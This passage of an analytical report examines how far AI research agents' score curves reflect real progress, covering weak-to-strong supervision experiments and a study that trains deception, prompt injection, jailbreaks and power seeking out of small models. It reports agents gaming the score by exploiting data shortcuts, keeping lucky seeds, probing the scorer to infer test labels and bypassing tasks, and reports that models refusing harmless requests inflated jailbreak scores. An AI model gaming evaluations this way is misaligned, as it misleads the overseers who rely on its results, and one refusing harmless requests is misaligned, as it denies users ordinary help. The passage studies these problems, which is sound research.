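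Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The main addition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the finding that the peak grows in line with √(log M), which rises by only 41% between a thousand comparisons and a million. With noise-free comparisons, the paper's formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well. The paper likens reward optimization to choosing among random normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to what an AAR does when it picks the best of many noisily scored methods.

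These formulas can't be used to calculate a safe number of agent-hours, because an AAR's search over training methods has no obvious equivalent of d. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### Research agents on unseen data

How much a research agent's score inflates depends heavily on the test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude agents on eight machine-learning datasets, for up to several hundred attempts each. The best-so-far scores stayed close to the scores on data the agents never saw. Each classification test had at least 5,000 examples, which keeps the sampling error of an accuracy score below 1 percentage point, so luck could raise the best score only slightly.

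*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports the opposite result. A coding agent looked for a way to estimate a new model's score on 107 computer tasks from 32 of them. It could check its methods against the results of only six models. Over 34 methods, the error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, which would look like almost complete success on a plot, but the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

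Inconsistent scoring can cause a similar problem. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested agents on past machine-learning competitions. Agents that split the data themselves and reported their own scores reached the 57th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. The researchers then scored every attempt on one fixed, hidden dataset and used another to choose the final submission. The agents then reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72. Choosing the final submission with the same dataset that had guided the search worked nearly as well, so the researchers attribute the earlier stagnation to noisy evaluation rather than memorization of the data.

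Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the percentile from running time and the number of agents. After they adjusted it for a newer model using runs with one and two agents, it predicted the results of runs with eight agents to within about 3.6 percentile points. Research agents' performance can therefore follow a scaling law on unseen data, at least in competitions where everyone accepts the score.

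### Separating real gain from selection

Researchers can measure the inflation directly by scoring the starting point and the winner on a fresh test set. Hu and Tang did this with 64 new questions, using a tenth of the resources of a search with 16 questions. The fresh test removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. They calculate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

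Researchers can also use a fresh set to choose among several finalists if the agents can no longer change them. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) explains that a statistical guarantee then has to cover only the finalists, whereas a choice based on the search data would need one for every program the agent could have written. Bertran and colleagues use a standard bound on the error, under which N finalists tested on m questions all score within √(ln(2N/0.05)/(2m)) of their true accuracy with 95% probability. With 5,000 questions, this margin is 2.4 percentage points for 10 finalists and 3.3 for 1,000. Once the agents search again in response to these results, the set is no longer fresh.

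New questions from the same benchmark share its quirks, so researchers also need a second measure that nobody optimized. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a study of agents that improve the software around a language model, describes gains that carried over to the test set for the wrong reasons. In one case, a stronger model had passed on knowledge specific to the benchmark. In another, the search, validation and test questions all shared the same artifact, so a higher test score did not necessarily reflect better mathematical reasoning. If the search for an honesty method used multiple-choice questions, a suitable second measure might use long conversations.

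To check whether a winning score came from luck in training, researchers can re-run the winner with new seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as a model's initial weights. Some AARs have searched for lucky seeds. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an adaptive search and a purely random one to find reward functions that help a simulated agent learn, and scored each function on three seeds per task. On ten fresh seeds, the scores of all three adaptive-search finalists fell. The leader dropped from 0.707 to 0.587, and another of the three took first place among them. The scores of the three random-search finalists all rose, and the best of them overtook the best adaptive one. Selection doesn't explain the rise, but it may have happened because different batches had originally been scored on different seeds, some harder than others. Because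 Metoyer chose the winners by these new scores, the final comparison used 20 further seeds.

Repeated runs use compute that could have tested new ideas. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Three used at least three-quarters of their measurements on repeats and missed better candidates. Another used only 14% on repeats and often failed to pick the best candidate it had measured. Replacing its last round with repeats of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of the loss from those wrong picks, so rechecking the leaders at the end is a poor substitute for some repetition throughout.

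Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter kind of repetition. They gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 128 tokens, but no access to the validation data or the original code. To see whether this would expose cheating, they let other agents read the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The new agents failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the 64 sound ones.

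Researchers can run a fresh test on methods from several ranks, such as the 1st, 20th, 50th and 100th, instead of only the best. If they retest only the winner and it drops from 10 points to 4, they can't tell whether the search scores were generally inflated or that one method was unusually lucky. Testing several ranks lets them plot fresh scores against search scores. When true gains and errors are normal and independent, the points scatter around a line whose slope, b, estimates how much of each extra search point is real. A flat line means that the search mostly ranked methods by luck, and a line that rises and then bends down at the top suggests overoptimization. Chen and colleagues audited their agents' methods at several ranks.

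## Performance gap recovered: training a strong model from weak supervision

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published a best-so-far curve that ends at 0.97, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (full success). Their AARs were working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

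### Weak teachers and strong students

The set-up comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Developers mostly align today's models by reinforcing the answers that human raters prefer, but raters probably couldn't judge a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous problem where a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor.

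The experiment needs a task with known answers, such as predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. It has three steps:

1. Researchers train the small model on the correct answers. It becomes the weak teacher and labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They train the large model on the teacher's labels. This model is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

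They then test all three models on new questions and calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 0.60, the ceiling model's is 0.80 and the student's is 0.794. The PGR is then (0.794 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.97. A student with an accuracy of 0.646 would have a PGR of 0.23, and one that copied its teacher's every answer, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher and exceeds 1 if it does better than the ceiling model.

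Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of what the task requires from its original training, so the teacher's labels only have to point it toward the right concept. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compares this to Bayesian reasoning. The labels fit the teacher's flawed rules better than they fit the truth, but the student starts out more inclined toward the truth than toward those rules.

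Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, the task closest to how developers align models, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Some changes to the training helped a great deal in certain settings, but none worked in every setting. For example, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher trained the strongest student. EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with smaller open models and tried several other changes, none of which helped consistently.

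Burns and colleagues also name two ways the analogy could make the problem look too easy. Future models will probably be very good at imitating people, so they may learn to reproduce human errors more readily than today's large models learn to reproduce the errors of small models. Today's large models were also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, but no such text exists for superhuman tasks.

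### How a small gap distorts the score

Because PGR divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling, it magnifies any error in the accuracies. If the errors in the student's, teacher's and ceiling's scores are e_s, e_w and e_c, and all are small compared with the gap, then

error in PGR ≈ [e_s − (1 − PGR) · e_w − PGR · e_c] / (ceiling − weak)

When PGR is near 1, error in the teacher's score hardly affects it, and error in the ceiling's score matters about as much as error in the student's. Suppose the three errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A PGR of 0.97 then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, but if the gap is 2 points, the formula gives about 0.7, which makes the PGR close to meaningless.

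Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with weak supervision on several datasets of human and AI preferences. In one case, the teacher scored 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%, a gap of only 0.26 points. The student scored 72.77%, for a PGR of 6.6, or 661%. The accuracies varied by about 0.7 points between training runs, more than twice that gap. Another student had a PGR of over 15 on its own dataset but did slightly worse than its teacher on a different one.

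PGR is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same pair of models and the same dataset, when the gap between weak and strong performance is large. You can't rank a PGR of 0.5 from one set-up against 0.8 from another without knowing the accuracies used to calculate them.

### The April experiment

Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, both freely available models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters. The performance gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

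The researchers built three tasks, each with two possible answers: deciding which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a math problem is right, and whether a program is right. The agents searched for methods only on the chat task, because they kept finding ways to solve the math and coding tasks without using the teacher or anything the student had learned. The chat test used unseen examples from the two training collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. It also used examples from two collections outside the training data, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, as an out-of-distribution test.

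To get a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods. The best reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contained the code for the human baselines. They posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its model's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. An agent could do this any number of times.

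After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents and training runs cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison shows that $18,000 worth of agent work raised this score far beyond what a week of expert tuning had achieved. It doesn't measure how much better the agents are at research than people, because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to build on. The agents also put in far more time, though the two efforts may have cost similar amounts. Two people working seven eight-hour days log 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid human researchers.

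### The curve and the agents' instructions

The main plot of PGR against agent-hours has one line for each agent and a bold best-so-far line for the whole team.

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, while all the agents on the other team started from the same instructions. The team with shared instructions did much worse. Anthropic puts that team's final PGR at almost triple the human baseline, so somewhat below 0.69.

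To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training (training a model on its own predictions). They then measured how evenly the agents were spread across the families at each moment, using the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if nine agents work in nine different families, and 0 if they all work in the same one. Entropy fell quickly in the team without separate directions and stayed higher in the team with them.

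The experiment had only one team of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference. Diversity doesn't seem to be necessary for progress in general. In Chen and colleagues' August study, diversity stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores kept rising. Agents in that study that started from a human researcher's specific idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Similarly, Wen and colleagues saw during development that giving agents a large pool of specific ideas made the search much worse. Vague directions may help because they lead agents to try different things without committing them to a plan.

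A fixed workflow also hurt results in these early trials. An agent that had to write a plan and then carry it out in full couldn't stop to check a doubtful assumption with a quick experiment. The researchers did not confirm this at full scale, but the effect of instructions makes it harder to read the curve as a return on compute. The same model on the same problem ended up at 0.97 or below 0.69 depending on how people had set it up. A laboratory that bought another 800 agent-hours could not assume it would get the same curve on its own problem.

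The researchers also worried that agents might raise the score by adding tricks that only work on one dataset. They tracked the number of lines of code, the number of lines in a simplified summary of each method, and Claude's rating of the code's complexity. All three rose with PGR early in the search. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity stayed nearly constant. This counts against added tricks as the source of the late gains, but it doesn't rule out overfitting, since picking a lucky random seed adds no code.

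### How one of the methods works

Several successful methods rely on working out which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, which the agents called "EM Posterior", uses Bayes' rule to do this and achieved a PGR of 0.78.

It starts by asking the strong model, before any training, which of two responses is better. It repeats the question with different wordings and with the responses in both orders, and turns the answers into a probability. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, based on how confident the teacher is, how stable the strong model's answers are, and whether the two agree. Because the method has no correct labels to check against, it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most likely.

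Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.21 and the teacher's label stands. The strong model trains on these corrected probabilities. Its new predictions then give a better estimate of the teacher's errors, and the method goes through the cycle twice.

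A more elaborate method reached 0.93. Part of it adjusts the student, without labels, so that it confidently prefers the same response regardless of the order in which the two appear. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with those solutions themselves would have.

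### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers took two methods from the chat task and applied them to math and coding. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not add or remove components. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where it was about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

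The 0.94 is probably the best evidence in the experiment. The agents had developed the method on chat data, so its success on the math problems can't come from quirks they found by searching those problems. Adjusting the settings gave the method a few extra chances, but hardly enough to explain such a high score.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset about the helpfulness of chat answers. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives this failure as much weight as the original success. The article and Anthropic's own summary both call the method the agents' best, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the posterior method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore doesn't show whether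 the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because Sonnet 4's base model only slightly preferred one response over the other. In the calculation above, the strong model gave A a 70% chance. If it gives A 52% instead, and the teacher prefers B and is right 60% of the time, the probability of A is about 42%. The method then keeps the teacher's label, so weak preferences leave it little to correct. The researchers had only asked the base model to answer "A" or "B" in a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gives to whole responses, would bring out stronger preferences.

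They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. Something similar happened on code, where a method that relied on predictions the strong model made before training failed because those predictions were poor. However, Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' methods in general tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents developed them.

Le and colleagues' experiments suggest a further limit on what we can conclude from a high PGR. They developed a training method that keeps students' internal representations close to the original model's. On their training dataset, these students slightly outperformed the ceiling on average. On other datasets of the same broad kind, they fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels for those datasets. A shortfall of 5.22 points remained even when the students' own training labels were correct.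 A PGR of 1 therefore means that a student matches a well-supervised model on a given test, but that model may itself do poorly on other datasets.

### How the agents gamed the score

None of the researchers predicted the ways in which agents would game PGR. They saw four kinds of behavior:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it. On the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right.
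- **Lucky seeds.** Agents trained a model many times with different random seeds, kept the best one, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation, where they did the same again.
- **Inferring test labels.** An agent can change one prediction and see whether the score goes up, which reveals the correct answer. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.
- **Bypassing the task.** On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to find out whether they worked, so they needed neither teacher nor student.

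Some of these affect the score more than others. On a 1,000-question test with a gap of 20 percentage points, five extra correct answers would add only 0.025 to PGR, but shortcuts can account for nearly all of the score.

Anthropic writes that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But when they patched the environment, agents found new loopholes. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but kept gaming the environment.

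The most worrying result is that shortcuts on the math and coding tasks also passed the out-of-distribution tests, probably because the researchers had built the training and test data in similar ways. If picking the most common answer usually works on one set of math problems, it may well work on harder ones too.

### How much of the rise is progress?

Wen and colleagues kept the models, data and scale the same throughout the search on the chat task, so their curve meets the fixed-target condition.

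Selection among noisy scores is harder to rule out. The researchers concede that with unlimited scoring, "essentially our test set is a validation set". Even a single choice based on the correct answers can raise PGR. When Burns and colleagues used the test answers to decide when to stop training, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot preferences and by 10 to 15 on the language tasks. They didn't count this as a valid method. They also held out both GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods.

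The agents had many more such choices, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. An accuracy near 79%, measured on 1,000 test questions, has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best of 1,000 equally good methods would therefore score about 4.2 points above its true accuracy, or less if the methods' errors are correlated. With a gap of 20 points, that adds about 0.2 to PGR, so selection could explain only the last part of the rise, from around 0.8. If the gap had been only 5 points, selection could have produced almost the entire rise. Selection on chat data also doesn't easily explain the high score on math.

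The agents' methods transferred well to math and moderately well to code, but showed no transfer to the production model. The production result should matter most to a laboratory deciding whether to use the methods, but it has the least evidence behind it.

The curve doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the researchers did not fit a formula to results from the early hours and use it to predict the later ones. The search had also reached a PGR of 0.97, near the top of the scale. Another 8,000 agent-hours could raise PGR only slightly on this task, even if they might contribute more to alignment, so a forecast would need a harder problem or a wider set of problems.

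The closest follow-up is Chen and colleagues' study, which gave agents several benchmarks at once and hid another from them completely. It is not an independent replication of the 0.97 result, because two of its three authors worked on the April experiment and it deals with different problems.

### Does the bottleneck move to evaluation?

Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments may make up for the agents' lack of "research taste", experienced researchers' sense of which ideas will work.

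Their own experience supports this for problems like weak-to-strong supervision. In five days, the agents produced more good methods than the researchers had expected, including in directions that looked unpromising. The researchers also worked hard to make the tasks resistant to gaming. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess from the difficulty whether a program was correct. Agents still gamed two of the three tasks. Wen and colleagues now recommend letting agents search across several datasets and testing the results on entirely new ones.

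The Sonnet 4 trial suggests that some work would remain even with a perfect evaluation. If the researchers' explanation is right, the obstacle was getting a clear preference out of a large model. Wen and colleagues also mention practical requirements that PGR leaves out, such as whether a method runs efficiently on a company's hardware.

More fundamentally, PGR requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. Researchers have them for chat preferences and math problems, but they won't have them for the superhuman tasks the experiment is meant to represent. Wen and colleagues hope to get around this by bootstrapping. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, people could use it to train AARs to judge aspects of research that have no clear score, such as whether a project is well planned.

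That plan requires some reason to believe that the method still works in the new domain. EleutherAI makes this point about weak-to-strong training in general, arguing that even if a model happens to generalize as intended, people have to verify that it did, which requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. They could test the method on easier cases of research judgment where the outcome is already known. But they would still be assuming that success there carries over to cases where the outcome is unknown, and PGR can't test that assumption.

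## Safety headroom closed: fixing ten alignment failures

Many faults in current language models already have public benchmarks, so researchers can study them without a weak teacher and a strong student. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* how well agents could train ten such faults out of small models. (They later gave the study a narrower title.) They measured success by the safety headroom closed, the share of the distance from a model's starting score to a perfect score that a training method covers. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls this the safety gap.

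### The closed fraction and the geometric mean

For a single benchmark, the closed fraction is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the model's score before the agents train it, and 1 is a perfect score. On one hallucination benchmark, which checks whether a model's answers stick to a given text, the baseline was 0.577. A method that raised the score to 0.75 would close 0.173/0.423, or 41%, of the headroom. A method that left the score unchanged would close 0%, and one that lowered it would get a negative percentage.

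The formula has the same form as PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score rather than another model's measured score, so the ceiling adds no error. The researchers excluded benchmarks with a baseline above 0.9 to avoid dividing by a tiny gap. They also excluded those with a baseline below 0.05, where the model may lack an ability that the test requires.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give (0.08)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.5. If any fraction is zero or negative, the score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing the easiest benchmark and neglecting the others.

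The drawback is that the score becomes very sensitive when one fraction is close to zero. With three benchmarks, multiplying any fraction by eight doubles the score, whether the fraction goes from 0.1 to 0.8 or from 0.01 to 0.08. The second change could easily be chance. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, and a score of 75% on a test of that size has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which is 7 points of headroom with a baseline of 0.577.

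The winning method for sycophancy had this problem. It closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its overall score of 26% implies only about 8% on the third. If chance had raised that 8% to 15%, the overall score would have been 32%.

### Five agents for each failure

Four "librarian" agents first searched the literature on each failure and wrote a shared survey of methods, with instructions for reproducing them. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. Each AAR began every attempt in a fresh session and kept a file of notes on what it had already tried.

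The researchers closed some of the loopholes that agents had used in the April experiment. An agent now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so it could no longer infer the test labels. It knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores but saw none of the questions. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or had the small model imitate the agent or any larger model. Without the rule against imitation, an agent could have raised the scores by having the small model copy Claude's answers.

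Each failure had one more benchmark, which was hidden from the agents in an account that only the scoring program could read. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers picked the model with the most room to improve. The table lists the results of the main runs and the relative size of a larger model on which the researchers later tried the method.

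| Failure | What the model does | Model trained | Headroom closed | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
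| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source text doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
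| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

These percentages don't rank the failures by how hard they are to fix, because the models and the benchmarks differ from row to row.

One of the failures was deception. The small model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly, but goes along with a document that names Sydney. The winning method, which an agent came up with, collects the model's own answers to neutral questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. Because this alone might teach the model to contradict any text it is given, the agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. The best human idea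 used the same basic approach.

### What the curves show

The best-so-far score rose on all ten failures. On average, it reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues did not try to predict later results from early ones, so these curves are records of improvement rather than scaling laws. The reward-hacking run included only 44 methods and ended at 96%, which leaves little room for improvement from a longer search.

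The height of a curve also depends on what the agents are allowed to do. In one set of runs on sycophancy, the researchers limited them to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Agents that could construct any examples they liked closed 4.5% of the headroom, even though they tried more methods than in any other run of the set. Agents that could also train the model to match the word-by-word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself reached 18.7%. Agents with no such limits reached 26.4%, using a copy whose internal activity they had pushed away from sycophancy.

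Other runs removed parts of the agents' set-up. Over the first 150 scored methods, the full set-up closed 23.3% of the headroom on sycophancy. Without the shared forum, agents closed 17.1%. Without internet access, but with a literature survey prepared beforehand, they closed 29.4%. The higher result without internet access is probably due to chance. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues note that repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than these gaps. A laboratory comparing the curves of an older and a newer agent would therefore need several runs of each.

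### Hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This result is unlikely to come from luck on the visible benchmarks, because the agents never received a score on the hidden one. But beating an untrained model is a low bar, and the researchers deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism in new material. For power seeking, for example, the agents worked with some text-adventure games and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. For deception, the hidden test also put the model under pressure to lie. It didn't cover lying on instruction, which the researchers treat as a separate problem.

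For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark and ran two further tests on it. In one, they used the method to train larger models, including some from other developers. The gains on the hidden benchmark persisted, even on a model 4.7 times the size of the original.

The other test was a behavioral audit, in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behavior and a judge model grades the result. The researchers used a tool called Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, and so did the larger models. Nobody had used the audit to choose a method, so it was the most independent test in the study.

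### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail. The team then implemented the method and trained the model with three random seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.9. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $130 over that time, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

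Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents also had the advantage of reporting the best of roughly 150 scores. The geometric mean disadvantages anyone with only one attempt, because a method that improves every benchmark but one still scores zero. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

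Much of the agents' advantage seems to have come from repeated attempts. They beat the best human idea immediately on reward hacking, but took 9.7 hours to beat it on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks.

One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. It shows agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and humans closing 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, compared with 82% for the agents' best method in the main run. Anthropic reports this smaller difference in its text, saying the agents' result was 20% above the best human proposal.

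### Climbing a single benchmark

To test whether the agents needed several benchmarks, the researchers gave one team only Open Prompt Injection, one of the three visible benchmarks for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On the other two, which test attacks from an online game called Tensor Trust, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, where the negative figure means the model got slightly worse. Under the usual scoring, that negative figure would have given the method a score of zero.

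Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the surface features of one benchmark. But their chart shows that it also closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection, a result the text doesn't mention. So the gain transferred, but only to one of three unseen tests. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent may resemble each other more than either resembles attacks from a game.

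If the researchers had judged this method only by its visible score and the hidden benchmark, as they judged the leading methods in the main runs, it would have looked like a general defense against prompt injection. Only the Tensor Trust scores showed that it wasn't. A single hidden benchmark is therefore a weak test of transfer. This is a problem for the main results too, although they are more convincing because the methods also had to improve several visible benchmarks.

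The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, one team per benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on the three scores in the suite that the team had not worked on. For each method, one score rose, two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

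One of the three scores in that average is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, according to the caption in Chen and colleagues' web version. A method could make a model both more resistant to jailbreaks and less helpful, and the two changes would cancel out in the average. But two of the three scores fell for every team, so each team's score must have fallen on at least one jailbreak benchmark. Working on one jailbreak benchmark did not reliably protect the model on the others.

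Agents also found that a model can score well on these benchmarks by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without this check, the leaderboards would have favored those methods. On HarmBench, they closed 80.1% of the headroom on average, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

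### Does a higher score mean a safer model?

The main audits covered only the selected methods, so they couldn't show whether a method with a higher score also does better in an audit. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues therefore ranked all methods that had a positive score and passed the capability check. They audited four methods from different parts of each ranking, with 100 conversations per method. The judge graded each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

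| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The audit showed large gains from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, but almost none from the middle to the top. On prompt injection, the middle method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points, and the winner improved on it by 6.6. On deception, the winner did slightly worse than the middle method, though the difference was well within the error.

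The lowest-ranked method for fixing deception had a positive score on the visible benchmarks, yet it made the model significantly worse in the audit than no training did. A small positive value of headroom closed is therefore not good evidence that a model has become safer.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for why the curve flattens at the top. Once a method does fairly well on the benchmarks, they may stop measuring anything that matters in an audit. The small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or each doubling of the score may improve the audit result by the same amount, so that equal increases in the score bring smaller and smaller gains, but never stop helping. A fourth possibility is that luck decides much of the order near the top of a leaderboard, so the winner is no better than many methods below it.

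If the benchmarks are the limit, more agent-hours on them are mostly wasted and the money should go into better tests. But the same search might continue to produce gains on larger models if the small models are the limit.

Testing four methods on each of two failures can't show whether the gains stop or merely slow down, because only two of the four lie in the upper half of the ranking. The audit is also too imprecise. On deception, the middle method scored 5.42 ± 0.64 and the winner 5.65 ± 0.61, so the winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. To detect a difference of 0.4 points reliably, the researchers would need roughly a thousand conversations with each model instead of a hundred. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the methods' benchmark scores were. If the middle method's score was already close to the winner's, there was little extra gain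 for the audit to find. A better experiment would audit many methods from the upper half of the ranking on all ten failures, and train each one several times.

Another experiment in the study gives further reason to doubt that the benchmark ranks the best methods correctly. The researchers ran two searches in which agents could train a method only if a judge model considered it surprising. On sycophancy, this requirement raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the new top method did worse in the audit than the old one and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the best score was 41% with or without the requirement, but the surprising method was far safer in the audit.

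### What the capability check misses

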